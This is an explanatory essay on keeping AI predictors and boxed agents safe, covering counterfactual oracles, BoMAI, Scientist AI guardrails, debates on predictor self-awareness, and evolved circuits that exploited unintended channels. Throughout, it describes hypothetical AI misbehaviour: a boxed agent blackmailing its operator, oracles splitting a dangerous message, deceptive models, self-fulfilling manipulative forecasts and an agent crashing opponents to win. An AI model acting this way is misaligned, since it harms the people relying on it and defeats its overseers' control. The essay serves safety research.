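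Rubi and Johannes considered asking for forecasts about a world with no oracle, but people in that world would still want answers and might build one. A world in which nobody could ever build an oracle avoids this problem, but it may be too unlike ours to help with questions about AI policy, and they knew of no way to train an oracle to predict it. They also suggested having the oracle predict a world in which a much simpler program with fixed forecasts had replaced it. This would stop the search for self-consistent forecasts while keeping the imagined world close to ours.

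Armstrong and O'Rourke also require that the oracle care only about the reward for its current question. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are harmless separately but dangerous together. The same could happen if people split one question between two oracles. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, and they ask each oracle for half of a 10-bit answer. If nobody can check the first half before receiving the second, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

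### An agent whose reward ends at the door

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) used a similar condition to design BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a reinforcement learner that could hold a long conversation. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and the agent gets zero reward for every remaining step.

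The agent tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. Any plan to gain power outside the room could take effect only after the operator had left, when that reward would be final. Cohen and colleagues therefore expect the agent to keep working on its task even if it were omniscient and knew exactly how to take over the world. They don't rely on its ignorance, and they expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that an outside world exists without ever observing it. But the room's walls must block every known way for information to travel.

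The agent learns partly from a human mentor, who takes over for a whole episode when the agent expects to learn enough from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would and needs the mentor less and less. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), contains an explicit limit. Take the probability of a mentor episode each time, square it and add up the squares over all episodes. The expected total is at most

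η × Ent(w) / (w(π) × w(μ)).

Here η sets how readily the agent calls the mentor, Ent(w) is the agent's initial uncertainty, and w(π) and w(μ) are the probabilities it initially gave to the mentor's true way of acting and to the true world. If the limit were 100, the expected number of episodes with at least a 50% chance of calling the mentor would be at most 400, because each adds at least 0.25 to the total being limited. But any complete description of the world starts with a tiny probability, so the real limit would be finite but enormous.

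#### Why the agent pays for memory

The argument about the door holds only if the agent's beliefs also support it. The computer stores each reward in memory after the operator types it. The agent might wonder whether it could trick the operator into starting something outside that would later tamper with that memory. In one world-model, the reward is the number the operator types, while in another it is whatever number the memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the past perfectly, so no amount of ordinary experience will show which is right.

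Cohen and colleagues use a memory penalty to favour the safe model. Each candidate world-model is a computer program that can use only a limited number of memory cells, ℓ, during an episode, but as many as it needs between episodes. The program's initial probability includes a factor of β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. A program that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode only has to track the room. One that makes the reward depend on later events outside must compute those events before it outputs the reward, which should take more cells. If β is 0.5, 20 extra cells make a program about a million times less likely at the start, and that ratio stays the same as long as the two programs make the same predictions.

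The proof by Cohen and colleagues depends on their Space Requirements Assumption. Under this assumption, any sufficiently accurate model in which the agent's actions affect its current reward through the outside world needs more memory during an episode than the true model does. If so, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with safe models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. Their evidence is that memory use increased with the size of the environment in programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks. This is much weaker than the assumption, which covers every sufficiently accurate model, including any that saves memory on some detail of the room and uses it for a crude rule about tampering. Cohen and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept and invite further tests.

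The guarantee also applies only eventually. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early period would be safe too, because the agent would learn that an open door ends its rewards long before it knew enough about the outside world to form elaborate plans. They also say that nobody could run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives.

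An indifferent agent may still cause harm. BoMAI earns reward for solutions that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could fix this by trial and error, for instance by asking the agent in the next episode for the best argument against a new proposal. They take blackmail more seriously. Because the agent doesn't care what happens outside, it could threaten to cause damage there unless the operator gives it a high reward. They say the operator could prevent the damage by leaving the room and doing nothing, but this works only if the operator also discards everything the agent produced in that episode, including the solution people wanted.

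### Scientist AI

Armstrong, O'Rourke and Cohen's group all start with a system that maximises reward, and try to make the outside world irrelevant to that reward. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues instead want a predictor that doesn't choose its answers to achieve anything. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they warned that current training methods could produce AI agents with goals nobody had specified, such as self-preservation. As an alternative, they proposed Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that would help human researchers and act as a guardrail against riskier AIs.

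*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the detailed safety argument. It calls a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. Such a predictor may know that its answers affect people, and the design requires it to forecast those effects, but its answers should depend only on its initial assumptions and its data. That makes them honest in a limited sense, since they can still be wrong.

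#### Statements with a source

The predictor assigns probabilities to statements that are either true or false. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, P(statement | data), which is the probability an ideal reasoner would assign after starting with a broad set of hypotheses and updating on a fixed body of data. Ordinary text is poor data because it mixes facts with lies, wishes and commands. A model that learns to continue such text may also learn to imitate the drives of the people who wrote it.

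Bengio and colleagues would therefore contextualise the data first. They would enter direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven results as facts. Nearly everything else would be entered as a record of who said it and when. If a forum user claims that Tern's server is in Oslo, the data would say "On 3 May, a forum user wrote that Tern's server is in Oslo". "Tern's server is in Oslo" is a separate statement, and the predictor has to assess whether its truth would help explain the post. Similarly, "I refuse to let anyone switch me off" becomes evidence about whoever said it, and the predictor has no reason to adopt that attitude itself.

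Bengio and colleagues set out these requirements but don't supply a program that meets them. They assume that facts will usually be the simplest explanation of what many different people say, and that the predictor will understand plain factual statements even in fields where its data contain almost only people's claims. They also say developers should not build the predictor from an existing language model, except in experiments, so it would have to learn from contextualised data from the start.

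#### Forecasting its own effects

The predictor treats the release of its answer as an event that changes the future but not the past, so it can estimate what would happen if someone released the answer 0.95, just as it can estimate the effects of a change in interest rates. An answer q to a question y is self-consistent if q = Q(y | do(release q)), where Q is the predictor's estimate and "do" marks a deliberate action.

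In the banking example, both 0.10 and 0.95 pass this test. The scaffold, which is ordinary program code around the predictor, chooses between them, and the predictor has no part in the choice. The scaffold applies explicit criteria that people can audit. If the criterion were the lower probability of harm, for example, it would release 0.10. Sometimes no answer is self-consistent. Suppose a forecast of at least 0.5 would prompt precautions that cut the risk to 0.05, while a lower forecast would leave the risk at 0.80. The scaffold could then release the least inconsistent forecast, just under 0.5, which would be about 0.3 too low.

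Unlike a counterfactual oracle, this system can give people forecasts that remain accurate after publication, but someone has to write down which self-consistent future the scaffold should prefer. Rubi and Johannes wanted to avoid this, because choosing the future that is better for humanity brings back the problem of specifying human values, and avoiding that problem was one reason to build an oracle. The preference is at least written in readable code instead of being inside a neural network.

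#### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training never selects a predictor for the effects of deploying its answers. Bengio and colleagues define this using symmetry. Any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and all the initial probabilities unchanged must also leave a predictor's score under the training objective unchanged, and the rule that updates the predictor must treat the original and reshuffled versions alike. For example, if a red future and a blue future are equally likely at the outset, training that rewarded predictors for bringing about the red one would fail this test, because swapping the colours would change the scores.

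In Bengio and colleagues' example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, with odds that depend partly on the published forecast. If a predictor has this symmetry, any upward push it gives at 3 must be matched by an equal downward push at −3, so it cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides. It could still steer the number towards 0, because that behaviour is its own mirror image. There is also nothing for the test to detect when the past already determines an outcome. Bengio and colleagues call invariant training a strong requirement that is hard to verify by observing a system's behaviour.

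### The guardrail and the safety bound

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if people receive the answer and if they don't. It withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by at least a set threshold. For example, an increase in probability from 0.001 to 0.002 raises the log-odds by about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. This rule assumes that saying nothing is the safe option, which may be false in an emergency.

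Small increases can also accumulate. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the increases added up, the odds would be about 22,000 times higher, even though every answer had passed the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume separately that a guardrail with ideal estimates would keep the total increase below an overall limit.

They call a predictor dangerous if its answers would push the total above that limit even with the guardrail in place. Since the guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates, a dangerous predictor is typically one that underestimates harm in many related cases. Their Theorem 5.26 limits the probability that training has produced such a predictor at any given step:

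P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues define R by sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the ideal posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training could increase that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines, because if the share after training is at most C × R in every band, it is at most C × R overall. Showing that both numbers are small is harder, and they acknowledge that nobody can compute either one directly.

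To suggest how small R might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 healthy users through 100 critical replies each would require the predictor to misjudge all 10,000 replies. If each error had an independent probability of 1 in 100, the chance of making them all would be 1 in 10^20,000. The researchers stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figures are only illustrative. But one network's errors are unlikely to be independent. If a single flaw, such as underrating the harm of flattery, made the predictor misjudge all 10,000 replies, and 1 in 100 predictors had that flaw, the chance would be 1 in 100. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues concede that dangerous predictors could stop being rare if harmful errors barely affect the loss.

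They suggest training many predictors and searching those with similar losses for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. Random initial settings also almost never produce an accurate predictor, so simple sampling would reveal little about the low-loss bands, where a useful predictor would be.

### Predictors that training cannot tell apart

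Rubi and Johannes raise a more general problem for any oracle that learns from historical data. None of the outcomes in those data depended on the oracle's own predictions, so the oracle cannot learn from them how to predict outcomes that do. Three versions of Tern might give identical answers about the past. The first reports what would happen if nobody read its answer, so it would announce a crisis risk of 0.10. The second chooses whichever announcement makes the future easiest to predict, which would be 0.95. The third accepts any forecast that remains correct after publication, so it might announce either. All three would get the same score in training, and nobody would see the difference until people began to rely on them.

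They concluded that an oracle that ignores the effects of its predictions would be ideal for safety, but that it is unlikely to arise by default and nobody knows how to train for it. They would therefore prefer an oracle that doesn't know it exists, as in Byrnes's 2019 proposal, although it might work out what it is from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions".

Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer. Their predictor must also answer questions such as "what happens if someone announces 0.95?", each of which has one correct answer. The scaffold chooses what to announce, so training no longer leaves that choice to the network. They suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. They also require an objective that only the ideal posterior satisfies perfectly. But no real predictor will satisfy it perfectly,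 and two predictors with the same small loss can make different mistakes. One might be slightly wrong about rainfall and the other about which announcements cause bank runs. The case for the safety of these imperfect predictors therefore depends on C and R again.

### Goals that nobody intended

Training that ignores consequences might still produce a predictor that has preferences about them, if the network learns to plan to predict better and then applies that ability to the outside world. Bengio and colleagues reply that training would not reward applying it there. A predictor with a harmful goal would also have to mislead the guardrail consistently over many questions without losing much accuracy elsewhere.

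Bengio and colleagues propose two further safeguards. First, the predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder to pursue a long plan. However, they allow the scaffold to supply a history of earlier answers when it asks about harm, which could restore some of that memory. Second, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements that might support an answer. The predictor gives each statement a probability, so people can inspect the reasoning. Any of the network's beliefs that don't fit into words could remain hidden, and Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved this problem.

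### Selection by the developers

Developers could reintroduce the incentive without changing the training objective. Suppose a company trains 20 predictors on the same historical data, uses each for several years and keeps the one with the most accurate published forecasts. In the banking example, the company would tend to keep a predictor whose announcements of 0.95 caused crises, although none of the 20 had received a reward for causing one.

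Bengio and colleagues explicitly forbid choosing between versions of a predictor by their accuracy after deployment, and would compare them only on fixed data. This prevents the most obvious form of selection for influence, but the rule covers one training run, and they allow later runs to include what happened after earlier answers. Over several product generations, a company might copy the designs that sold well or seemed most accurate in use, and gradually select for influence this way. To avoid this, it would have to ignore much of what it learned from its customers, and its competitors might not do the same.

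### Building an agent around the predictor

One of Byrnes's commenters expected people to build agents around any powerful predictor. For example, someone could write a program that proposes 10,000 plans for making a company richer, asks the predictor how well each would work and carries out the best one. The whole system would then have a goal, even though the predictor had none. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees don't rule out such uses. They would put any goals in scaffold code that people can inspect and have the guardrail check each action. They leave the safety of such agents to future work.

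A guardrail that works well for ordinary questions could fail here. If it wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and 5,000 of the 10,000 plans are harmful, about five harmful plans will pass. A program that ranks plans only by profit will choose one of those five if it has a higher predicted profit than every safe plan.

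## Whether training on prediction produces a concept of self

Byrnes's 2019 proposal assumed that a predictor could learn almost everything about the world and still form no concept of itself. If it did form one, any agent built around the predictor would have that concept too. Critics of the assumption have argued from what training favours, and defenders from what the data contain. Both sides have also drawn on idealised reasoners, whose properties can be proved.

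### Ideal reasoners that cannot contain themselves

Solomonoff induction, one of Byrnes's examples of a self-unaware system, treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data it receives came from. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a program 10 bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. As data arrive, the method drops every program whose output doesn't match them and predicts the next bit by a weighted vote of the rest.

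Solomonoff induction cannot be one of its own hypotheses, because those are all programs and no program can compute its predictions. Suppose some program P could compute the method's best guess about the next bit. A slightly longer program could then run P and output the opposite bit every time, producing a computable sequence on which P was always wrong. But Solomonoff induction makes only a finite number of wrong guesses on any computable sequence, so P cannot exist.

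AIXI, an ideal agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, chooses actions as well as making predictions. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes AIXI's actions as input and returns the observations and rewards that AIXI will receive. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward. In every hypothesis, its actions are inputs from outside the hypothetical world, not choices made by something inside it.

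This causes the anvil problem, a standard example in embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. In the example, AIXI somehow runs on a computer in a robot, and an anvil hangs over the computer. AIXI can predict that the anvil would flatten a metal box. But every world it considers still takes its actions as input after the anvil lands, so it has no hypothesis in which it stops choosing. If its other evidence slightly favours dropping the anvil, AIXI will drop it.

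AIXI's defenders reply that rewards would teach it caution. If its reward falls whenever the robot gets close to fire or acid, a short program that links damage to low reward will gain weight. An anvil that destroys the computer in one blow gives no such warning, but the defenders say sudden dangers are a problem for every agent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a person who has never been hit by an anvil can learn from anatomy that thinking happens in the brain, while AIXI has no hypothesis that would let it reach the equivalent conclusion.

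Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to turn such informal complaints into proofs. They focus on a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions and its observations as a single history to predict, so it has to predict itself as well as the world.

A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* cited the anvil problem against Byrnes, arguing that no real system has a boundary between its inside and its outside. That is true of the hardware, but the example also shows that a reasoner can be part of the world without believing that it is. The example isn't reassuring, because AIXI, the reasoner in it, still knows a great deal about what its actions do and would use that knowledge to get reward, even though it lacks the belief that its computing happens somewhere.

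These results also rule out only an exact copy. Byrnes replied to another commenter that people don't simulate themselves perfectly either, yet they still have some understanding of themselves. More importantly, he later corrected himself to say that Solomonoff induction only selects the program that makes the predictions. That program is computable, so it could contain a rough model of a program like itself, regardless of what the selection method can represent. The same is true of neural networks. Byrnes considered gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error, a well-understood algorithm, but he was unwilling to say what the resulting world-model would be or do.

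### The Predict-O-Matic

Most of the debate about real training began with *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 short story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski about a prediction machine that influences the world through its forecasts. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) argued that such a machine would probably lack a concept of itself. He called it a dualist because, like a philosopher who separates mind from matter, it would not treat its own thinking as part of the world. Like Byrnes's oracle in Mexico, it might read about itself, but it would model the machine it read about like anything else. Maxwell suspected that programmers would have to write special code to make it treat that machine differently.

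He compared the machine to an aspiring neuroscientist. People don't know how brains work just because they have one, so neuroscientists have to find out by observation. In the same way, a machine learning model doesn't automatically know its own code.

Maxwell also argued that the machine could not take its own forecast into account, because it had not made the forecast yet. He contrasted the machine with a famous stock analyst who thinks Acme's shares will still be overpriced in a month. Before publishing, she realises that her column would make investors sell, so the shares would no longer be overpriced. She therefore looks for a forecast that will still be true after people have read it, which is called a fixed point or self-consistent forecast. A program that simply predicts does not need this extra step.

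Demski answered in the comments that a machine may become fairly predictable to itself. If Tern has given cautious forecasts about banks for years, it can predict that its next one will be cautious too before making it. If its forecasts were changing quickly, these predictions would be worse. So the argument from timing shows that the machine can't predict its own forecast with certainty, but it may still have a useful estimate.

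Maxwell had offered $100 for a clear account of how a dualist machine could go wrong, and a commenter called Bunthut won. In Bunthut's example, the machine predicts that "the metal box on your desk", which is in fact the machine itself, will always give whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paper clips. You ask how likely your digital records are to survive for 100 years. That depends on how well you protect them, which depends on the box's forecast. A pessimistic forecast would make you buy more paper, and so more clips, so the machine predicts that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability. The machine then gives that probability as its answer, which is correct because giving it makes it true.

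The belief about the box was false until the machine acted on it. The machine didn't need a detailed simulation of itself or the thought "I am that box", so lacking a concept of self would not have prevented the harm. However, the example doesn't explain why a machine would form such an odd belief.

### The cost of a second copy

Evan Hubinger, commenting as evhub, thought that training would tend to remove the separation that Maxwell described. If the data contain enough information about a predictor for it to need some model of itself, the network holds information about how it predicts in both the machinery that makes the predictions and the world-model. A network that used the same machinery for both would be simpler, and machine learning favours simple solutions.

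Maxwell objected that a compression program such as zip isn't especially good at compressing its own source code. Hubinger replied that the argument concerns the simplicity of the model, not the data. In GPT-2, training produced nearly everything that determines how the network predicts, so a second description of how it predicts would make the learned model longer. This seems to answer the objection, because programmers wrote zip's method by hand and zip has no learned description of itself to merge with it.

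A simple calculation shows when sharing would win. Let S be the number of bits that a separate self-model takes up, and let P be the cost of a pointer, meaning whatever allows the network to reuse its own machinery when a passage is about the predictor. Suppose that n passages in the data describe or quote the predictor, and that either kind of self-model saves g bits of prediction error on each. The network does best with a pointer if P is less than both S and n × g. With the invented values P = 300, S = 5,000 and g = 2, the net savings in bits are:

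| Passages about the predictor | Separate self-model | Pointer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5,000 | −300 |
| 100 | −4,800 | −100 |
| 1,000 | −3,000 | +1,700 |
| 10,000 | +15,000 | +19,700 |

If the training data contains no passages about the network, Maxwell is right that the simplest network has no model of itself. Hubinger accepted this, asking why a network would model itself if the data weren't about it. But the network needs far fewer such passages if it can reuse a model it already has. A pointer to that model is worth adding after 150 passages, compared with 2,500 for a separate self-model.

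Nobody in the debate measured P, and it might be large. A typical language model passes each word through a fixed series of layers. By the time the later layers have detected that a passage is about the predictor, the earlier layers have finished and cannot run on a different input until the next word. The network might therefore need a second copy of some machinery. Gradient descent also doesn't count bits, so its preference for simplicity is only a tendency.

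Maxwell also replied that the pointer would amount to using knowledge of one thing to predict another, which doesn't require believing that they are the same thing. If he assumes that a new stapler works like the staplers he has seen, he avoids learning about it from scratch, but he doesn't conclude that all staplers are the same object. Similarly, a woman might guess what her twin will order by imagining what she would order herself, without concluding that she is her twin. Hubinger was not persuaded and still expected simplicity to rule out a dualist machine.

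The disagreement is partly about what counts as a concept of self. With a pointer, the network's own processing shapes its beliefs about a program called Tern. Self-location would also require news about Tern to change what the network writes. Simplicity is a good reason to expect a pointer, but a weaker reason to expect self-location.

### When predictions change the data

Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, argued that training itself could favour a predictor that understands its own influence. If such a predictor found self-fulfilling forecasts, it would score well, and training would keep it. He and Maxwell eventually realised they had different kinds of training in mind. Maxwell meant training on a fixed set of situations and outcomes, which no forecast could affect, while Finnveden meant training in which the machine forecasts the real future and then learns from what happens. Maxwell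 thought this sounded more like reinforcement learning. Finnveden agreed, but pointed out that developers might do it while believing they were only training a predictor.

The banking example shows how this could happen. A forecast below 0.5 leads to a crisis risk of 0.10, and any other forecast leads to a risk of 0.95. Gradient descent treats each outcome as given. If Tern starts with a forecast of 0.30, crises will occur in about one year in ten, and training will move the forecast down towards 0.10. If Tern starts at 0.60, training will move the forecast up towards 0.95. In both cases Tern ends up at a fixed point without representing its influence on depositors.

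The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy described a small model of the same effect. On each round, a predictor announces A or B. If it announces A, A happens 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. If it announces B, B always happens. The predictor assumes that each outcome has a fixed frequency, estimates that frequency from past rounds, and announces each outcome at its estimated frequency. If it announces B with frequency f, then B occurs with frequency f + 0.01(1 − f), which is more than f unless f is 1. The predictor therefore ends up announcing B all the time. If each new version of the predictor copied the frequencies that the last one had observed, the share of A would halve about every 69 versions.

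A tendency towards self-fulfilling forecasts is therefore not evidence that a predictor has a concept of itself. Finnveden's argument is more convincing for new questions. A predictor can't have already drifted towards a fixed point on a question nobody has asked before, so being able to work out how people would react to its answer would give it an advantage.

### Staying inside the algorithm

By 2021 Byrnes no longer wanted to rule out self-awareness, and *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* relies on two other distinctions. One is between predictive and postdictive training. In postdictive training, the right answer is fixed before the guess, so the guess cannot influence it. GPT-3 learned this way, from text that already existed, and Byrnes thinks brains mostly do too. If you open a parcel expecting a book and see a screwdriver, the light from the screwdriver has already reached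 your eye when your expectation fails. True predictive training, which he considers rare, would be more like getting off a late train, recalling exactly what you thought when you boarded, and correcting the reasoning behind your forecast.

Postdictive training removes the incentive to make forecasts come true, but people can bring it back. In one example, people secretly watch a predictor's guesses about share prices. When it keeps predicting a rise that doesn't come, they decide that the share is cheap and buy it, so the price goes up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing. Its predictions of a rise therefore tend to come true, while its predictions of a fall often don't, and it gradually stops predicting falls. One remedy is to tell the predictor what people saw and did. It could then learn the real reason for the rise, but that reason includes its own guesses, so preventing a distorted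 picture of the world in this case means giving the predictor more information about itself.

Byrnes's other distinction is between "within-universe" and "fourth-wall-breaking" processing, the latter named after the imaginary wall between actors and their audience. Every step of a computation has consequences inside the intended algorithm, and these would be the same if the program ran in encrypted form in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. Every step also has consequences that pass through the rest of the world, such as heat, or a person reading the output. Processing is within-universe if no step happens because of its anticipated consequences outside the algorithm, and fourth-wall-breaking if any step does.

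"Anticipated" doesn't require an explicit forecast. A robot that learns by trial and error may move its arm at random, receive a reward and repeat the movement. The second movement breaks the fourth wall because it results partly from what the first did in the world. If the same algorithm controls a simulated robot, its processing is within-universe because the arm and the reward are both part of the program.

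A predictor that learns to predict a copy of its own activity also stays within the algorithm, unless it acts now because that will affect what it has to predict next. The distinction therefore separates self-knowledge from attempts at influence, which the term "self-unaware" had conflated. It also allows a predictor to search for better ways to process its data, as long as the search ignores outside effects.

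#### The first small step

Byrnes argued, as a low-confidence hunch, that postdictive training would keep a predictor within the algorithm. Gradient descent tends to produce an ability if having a little of it improves the score and having more improves it further. A crude ability to plan can earn a reinforcement learner a little more reward, so training develops it. But if a text predictor starts to consider how its processing affects the outside world, this can't change the next word of a newspaper from 1998, so training doesn't reward that first step and never develops the ability further.

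A commenter replied that an ability can appear without being rewarded itself if it is part of the simplest network that performs the task. The commenter was worried about deceptive models, which behave well in training because that serves their own goals, and expected them mainly because they might be simpler. Byrnes found this plausible for a robot that runs a factory. Such a robot has to plan in the real world anyway, to deal with suppliers and repair itself, and the simplest one might aim all that planning at a trivial goal, such as turning its camera image white. A text predictor never has to plan in the real world, so he expected a predictor without this ability to be simpler and just as accurate.

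The commenter doubted that planning would be a separate part that training could leave out, because a good predictor already builds models and searches through strategies, and planning might come with those abilities. Byrnes disagreed but was not very certain.

The commenter seems to be right that a predictor needs planning machinery, since continuing a chess game or a general's memoirs requires working out what a good planner would do. But the predictor would also have to apply that machinery to its own outputs. This is like the pointer in the earlier calculation, except that it saves no bits on fixed text, so even one extra bit would be too many. Simplicity would therefore favour Byrnes's side unless keeping the machinery away from the network's own outputs took more bits than letting it apply everywhere. Neither Byrnes nor the commenter had evidence about which takes more bits.

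#### Two hard cases

Byrnes himself noted that his argument might not cover people who try to influence whoever is simulating our world. Their attempts would break the fourth wall even if they failed, because his definition depends on what a step is for. Another reader argued that a predictor of general text would have to understand attempts to escape from software to predict reports about computer security, or even posts like Byrnes's own. Byrnes agreed, but thought that a predictor could understand such attempts by others without treating its own processing as part of the physical world.

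The second case is an agent inside the predictor's model. Byrnes imagines being someone who suspects he is in a simulation, looks for evidence and tries to break out. A predictor that models him in enough detail might carry out the operations he would try. If one of those operations exploited a real hardware fault, the simulated Byrnes could take control of the predictor, even though the predictor itself had no such aim. Kosoy had described a similar danger in 2019. Some of a predictor's hypotheses might themselves be agents, which could make correct predictions to gain influence and later make a prediction that served their own goals.

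Byrnes thought that developers could handle this like any other contact with a hostile agent, by protecting the AI early in training until it was capable enough to protect itself. The larger AI could learn not to simulate a suspicious algorithm step by step, or to do so only in a secure sandbox. He also expected the predictor to do only a limited amount of computing before the rest of the AI checked on it again. The danger seems to require a very detailed simulation, since a predictor can guess what a burglar will say in a novel without being able to pick a lock. But the defence relies on an AI that is already self-aware and well-intentioned, so it wouldn't help a predictor that had to be safe by itself.

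### Which kinds of training the arguments cover

The arguments conflict less than they first appear to, because they apply to different kinds of training:

| Training | Reason to form a self-model | Reason to aim at outside effects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text from before language models | Almost none | None from the score |
| Fixed recent text, much of it about language models | A pointer may save more than it costs | None from the score in a single run |
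| Real forecasts, scored after people have read them | Useful for new questions | Forecasts that make themselves true score well |
| Reinforcement learning with human ratings | Helps to predict what earns reward | Effects on the rater earn reward |

A self-unaware predictor is most plausible in the first row. That row no longer describes current language models, because their training text includes years of articles about such models and many passages that the models wrote. Almost all of this text concerns earlier models, but a new model's own machinery is probably a good guide to what an earlier one would write, so a pointer to that machinery could save bits on many passages. The pointer would be to language models in general. To learn which one it was, the model would need more specific training, such as a later stage in which it was repeatedly told its name.

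Reinforcement learning after the main training changes the case again, and Byrnes never claimed that his argument covered it. How much the case changes may depend on where the reward comes from. If a program checks the answer to a sum and returns a score, the whole exchange arguably stays within the algorithm, as it does for the simulated robot. But if a person reads and rates the answer, the reward passes through the outside world, and training strengthens an answer partly because of its effect on the reader.

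## Whether an AI can act through channels it does not know about

A system can't plan to use a channel it doesn't know about, which is the main protection offered by its ignorance about itself. But it can still affect the world without planning to, and training may then strengthen whatever caused the effect. Engineers saw something similar in the 1990s in circuits far simpler than AI systems.

### Circuits that used whatever was there

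*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to make an oscillator, a circuit whose voltage alternates at a steady rate. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor. Layzell wanted to do without one, so he let an evolutionary algorithm connect ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. A computer set up each candidate circuit on the real board, scored it, and bred the next generation mainly from the best ones, with random changes. The score was the strength of the output signal plus a bonus for a steady frequency near 25,000 cycles per second.

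Half of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. But some circuits scored highly without oscillating steadily. They seem to have picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them. The metal tracks on the board acted as an aerial, and the signals were steady enough over each 2-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. Layzell had given the bonus only above 60 cycles per second so that the 50-cycle hum of the mains would not earn it, but this did not exclude the signals from the computers.

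Other circuits came to depend on equipment in the room. Some stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, and others when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. This required no knowledge of radio or of the room. The algorithm stored each circuit's switch settings and a score for its performance.

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, had used the same approach on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections a user can change by loading a file. He wanted a circuit that could tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000, using 100 of the chip's cells and no clock. A signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, so the circuit had to tell apart intervals about 100,000 times longer than that. None of the first 50 random designs could distinguish the tones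 at all. After about 4,100 generations, the best design seemed to do it perfectly.

Thompson then held constant the outputs of as many cells as he could without affecting the result. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of these had no connection through which they could influence the output. Holding one of them constant still made the circuit perform much worse. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers had meant its parts to perform digital logic, but as Thompson pointed out, evolution was not limited to that, and it used whatever the transistors happened to do.

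Thompson's evolved circuit was less delicate than later summaries suggest. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) says that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory, but Thompson found that it worked across the whole 10-degree range in which it had evolved. When he moved the final population to another part of the chip, the design that had been best lost about 7% of its score, but another scored within 0.1% of perfect.

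Newer chips also differ from one another. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 million cycles per second, a spread of about 6%. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports an evolved circuit on a modern chip that does a task like Thompson's.

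These experiments are weaker evidence about AI than they may seem. The circuits had no clock, so small physical effects could change what they did. The processors that run AI systems follow a clock and treat every voltage as a 0 or a 1, so most such effects don't change their results. The circuits also mostly received signals or used effects inside the hardware, whereas a boxed AI would be more dangerous if it sent signals out.

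A 1997 student project is closer to that case. Lehman and colleagues describe a tournament of programs that played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. The network received only the positions on the board, so it had no information about its opponents' memory. But the crashes counted as wins, and the algorithm kept the designs that caused them.

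### Lucky accidents and plans

In the discussion under *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes accepted that accidents of this kind happen but argued that they are much less dangerous than plans. He compared a rock, bacteria and a person. A rock produces a good result no more often than chance. Bacteria produce one by chance at first, and evolution then makes whatever led to it more common. A person can think ahead and so aim for the result from the start.

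He also separated "Algorithm Land", which contains a program's variables and functions, from the real world of atoms. A brilliant chess move is important in Algorithm Land but is physically just another pattern of switching transistors. Operations that sent out a radio signal would have a physical effect but would be pointless arithmetic within the program. A chess program with no picture of the physical world can therefore plan only chess. It might still stumble on a helpful physical effect and repeat it, but Byrnes thought the usual disaster scenarios, such as an AI seizing the power grid, need far too many unlikely steps to happen this way.

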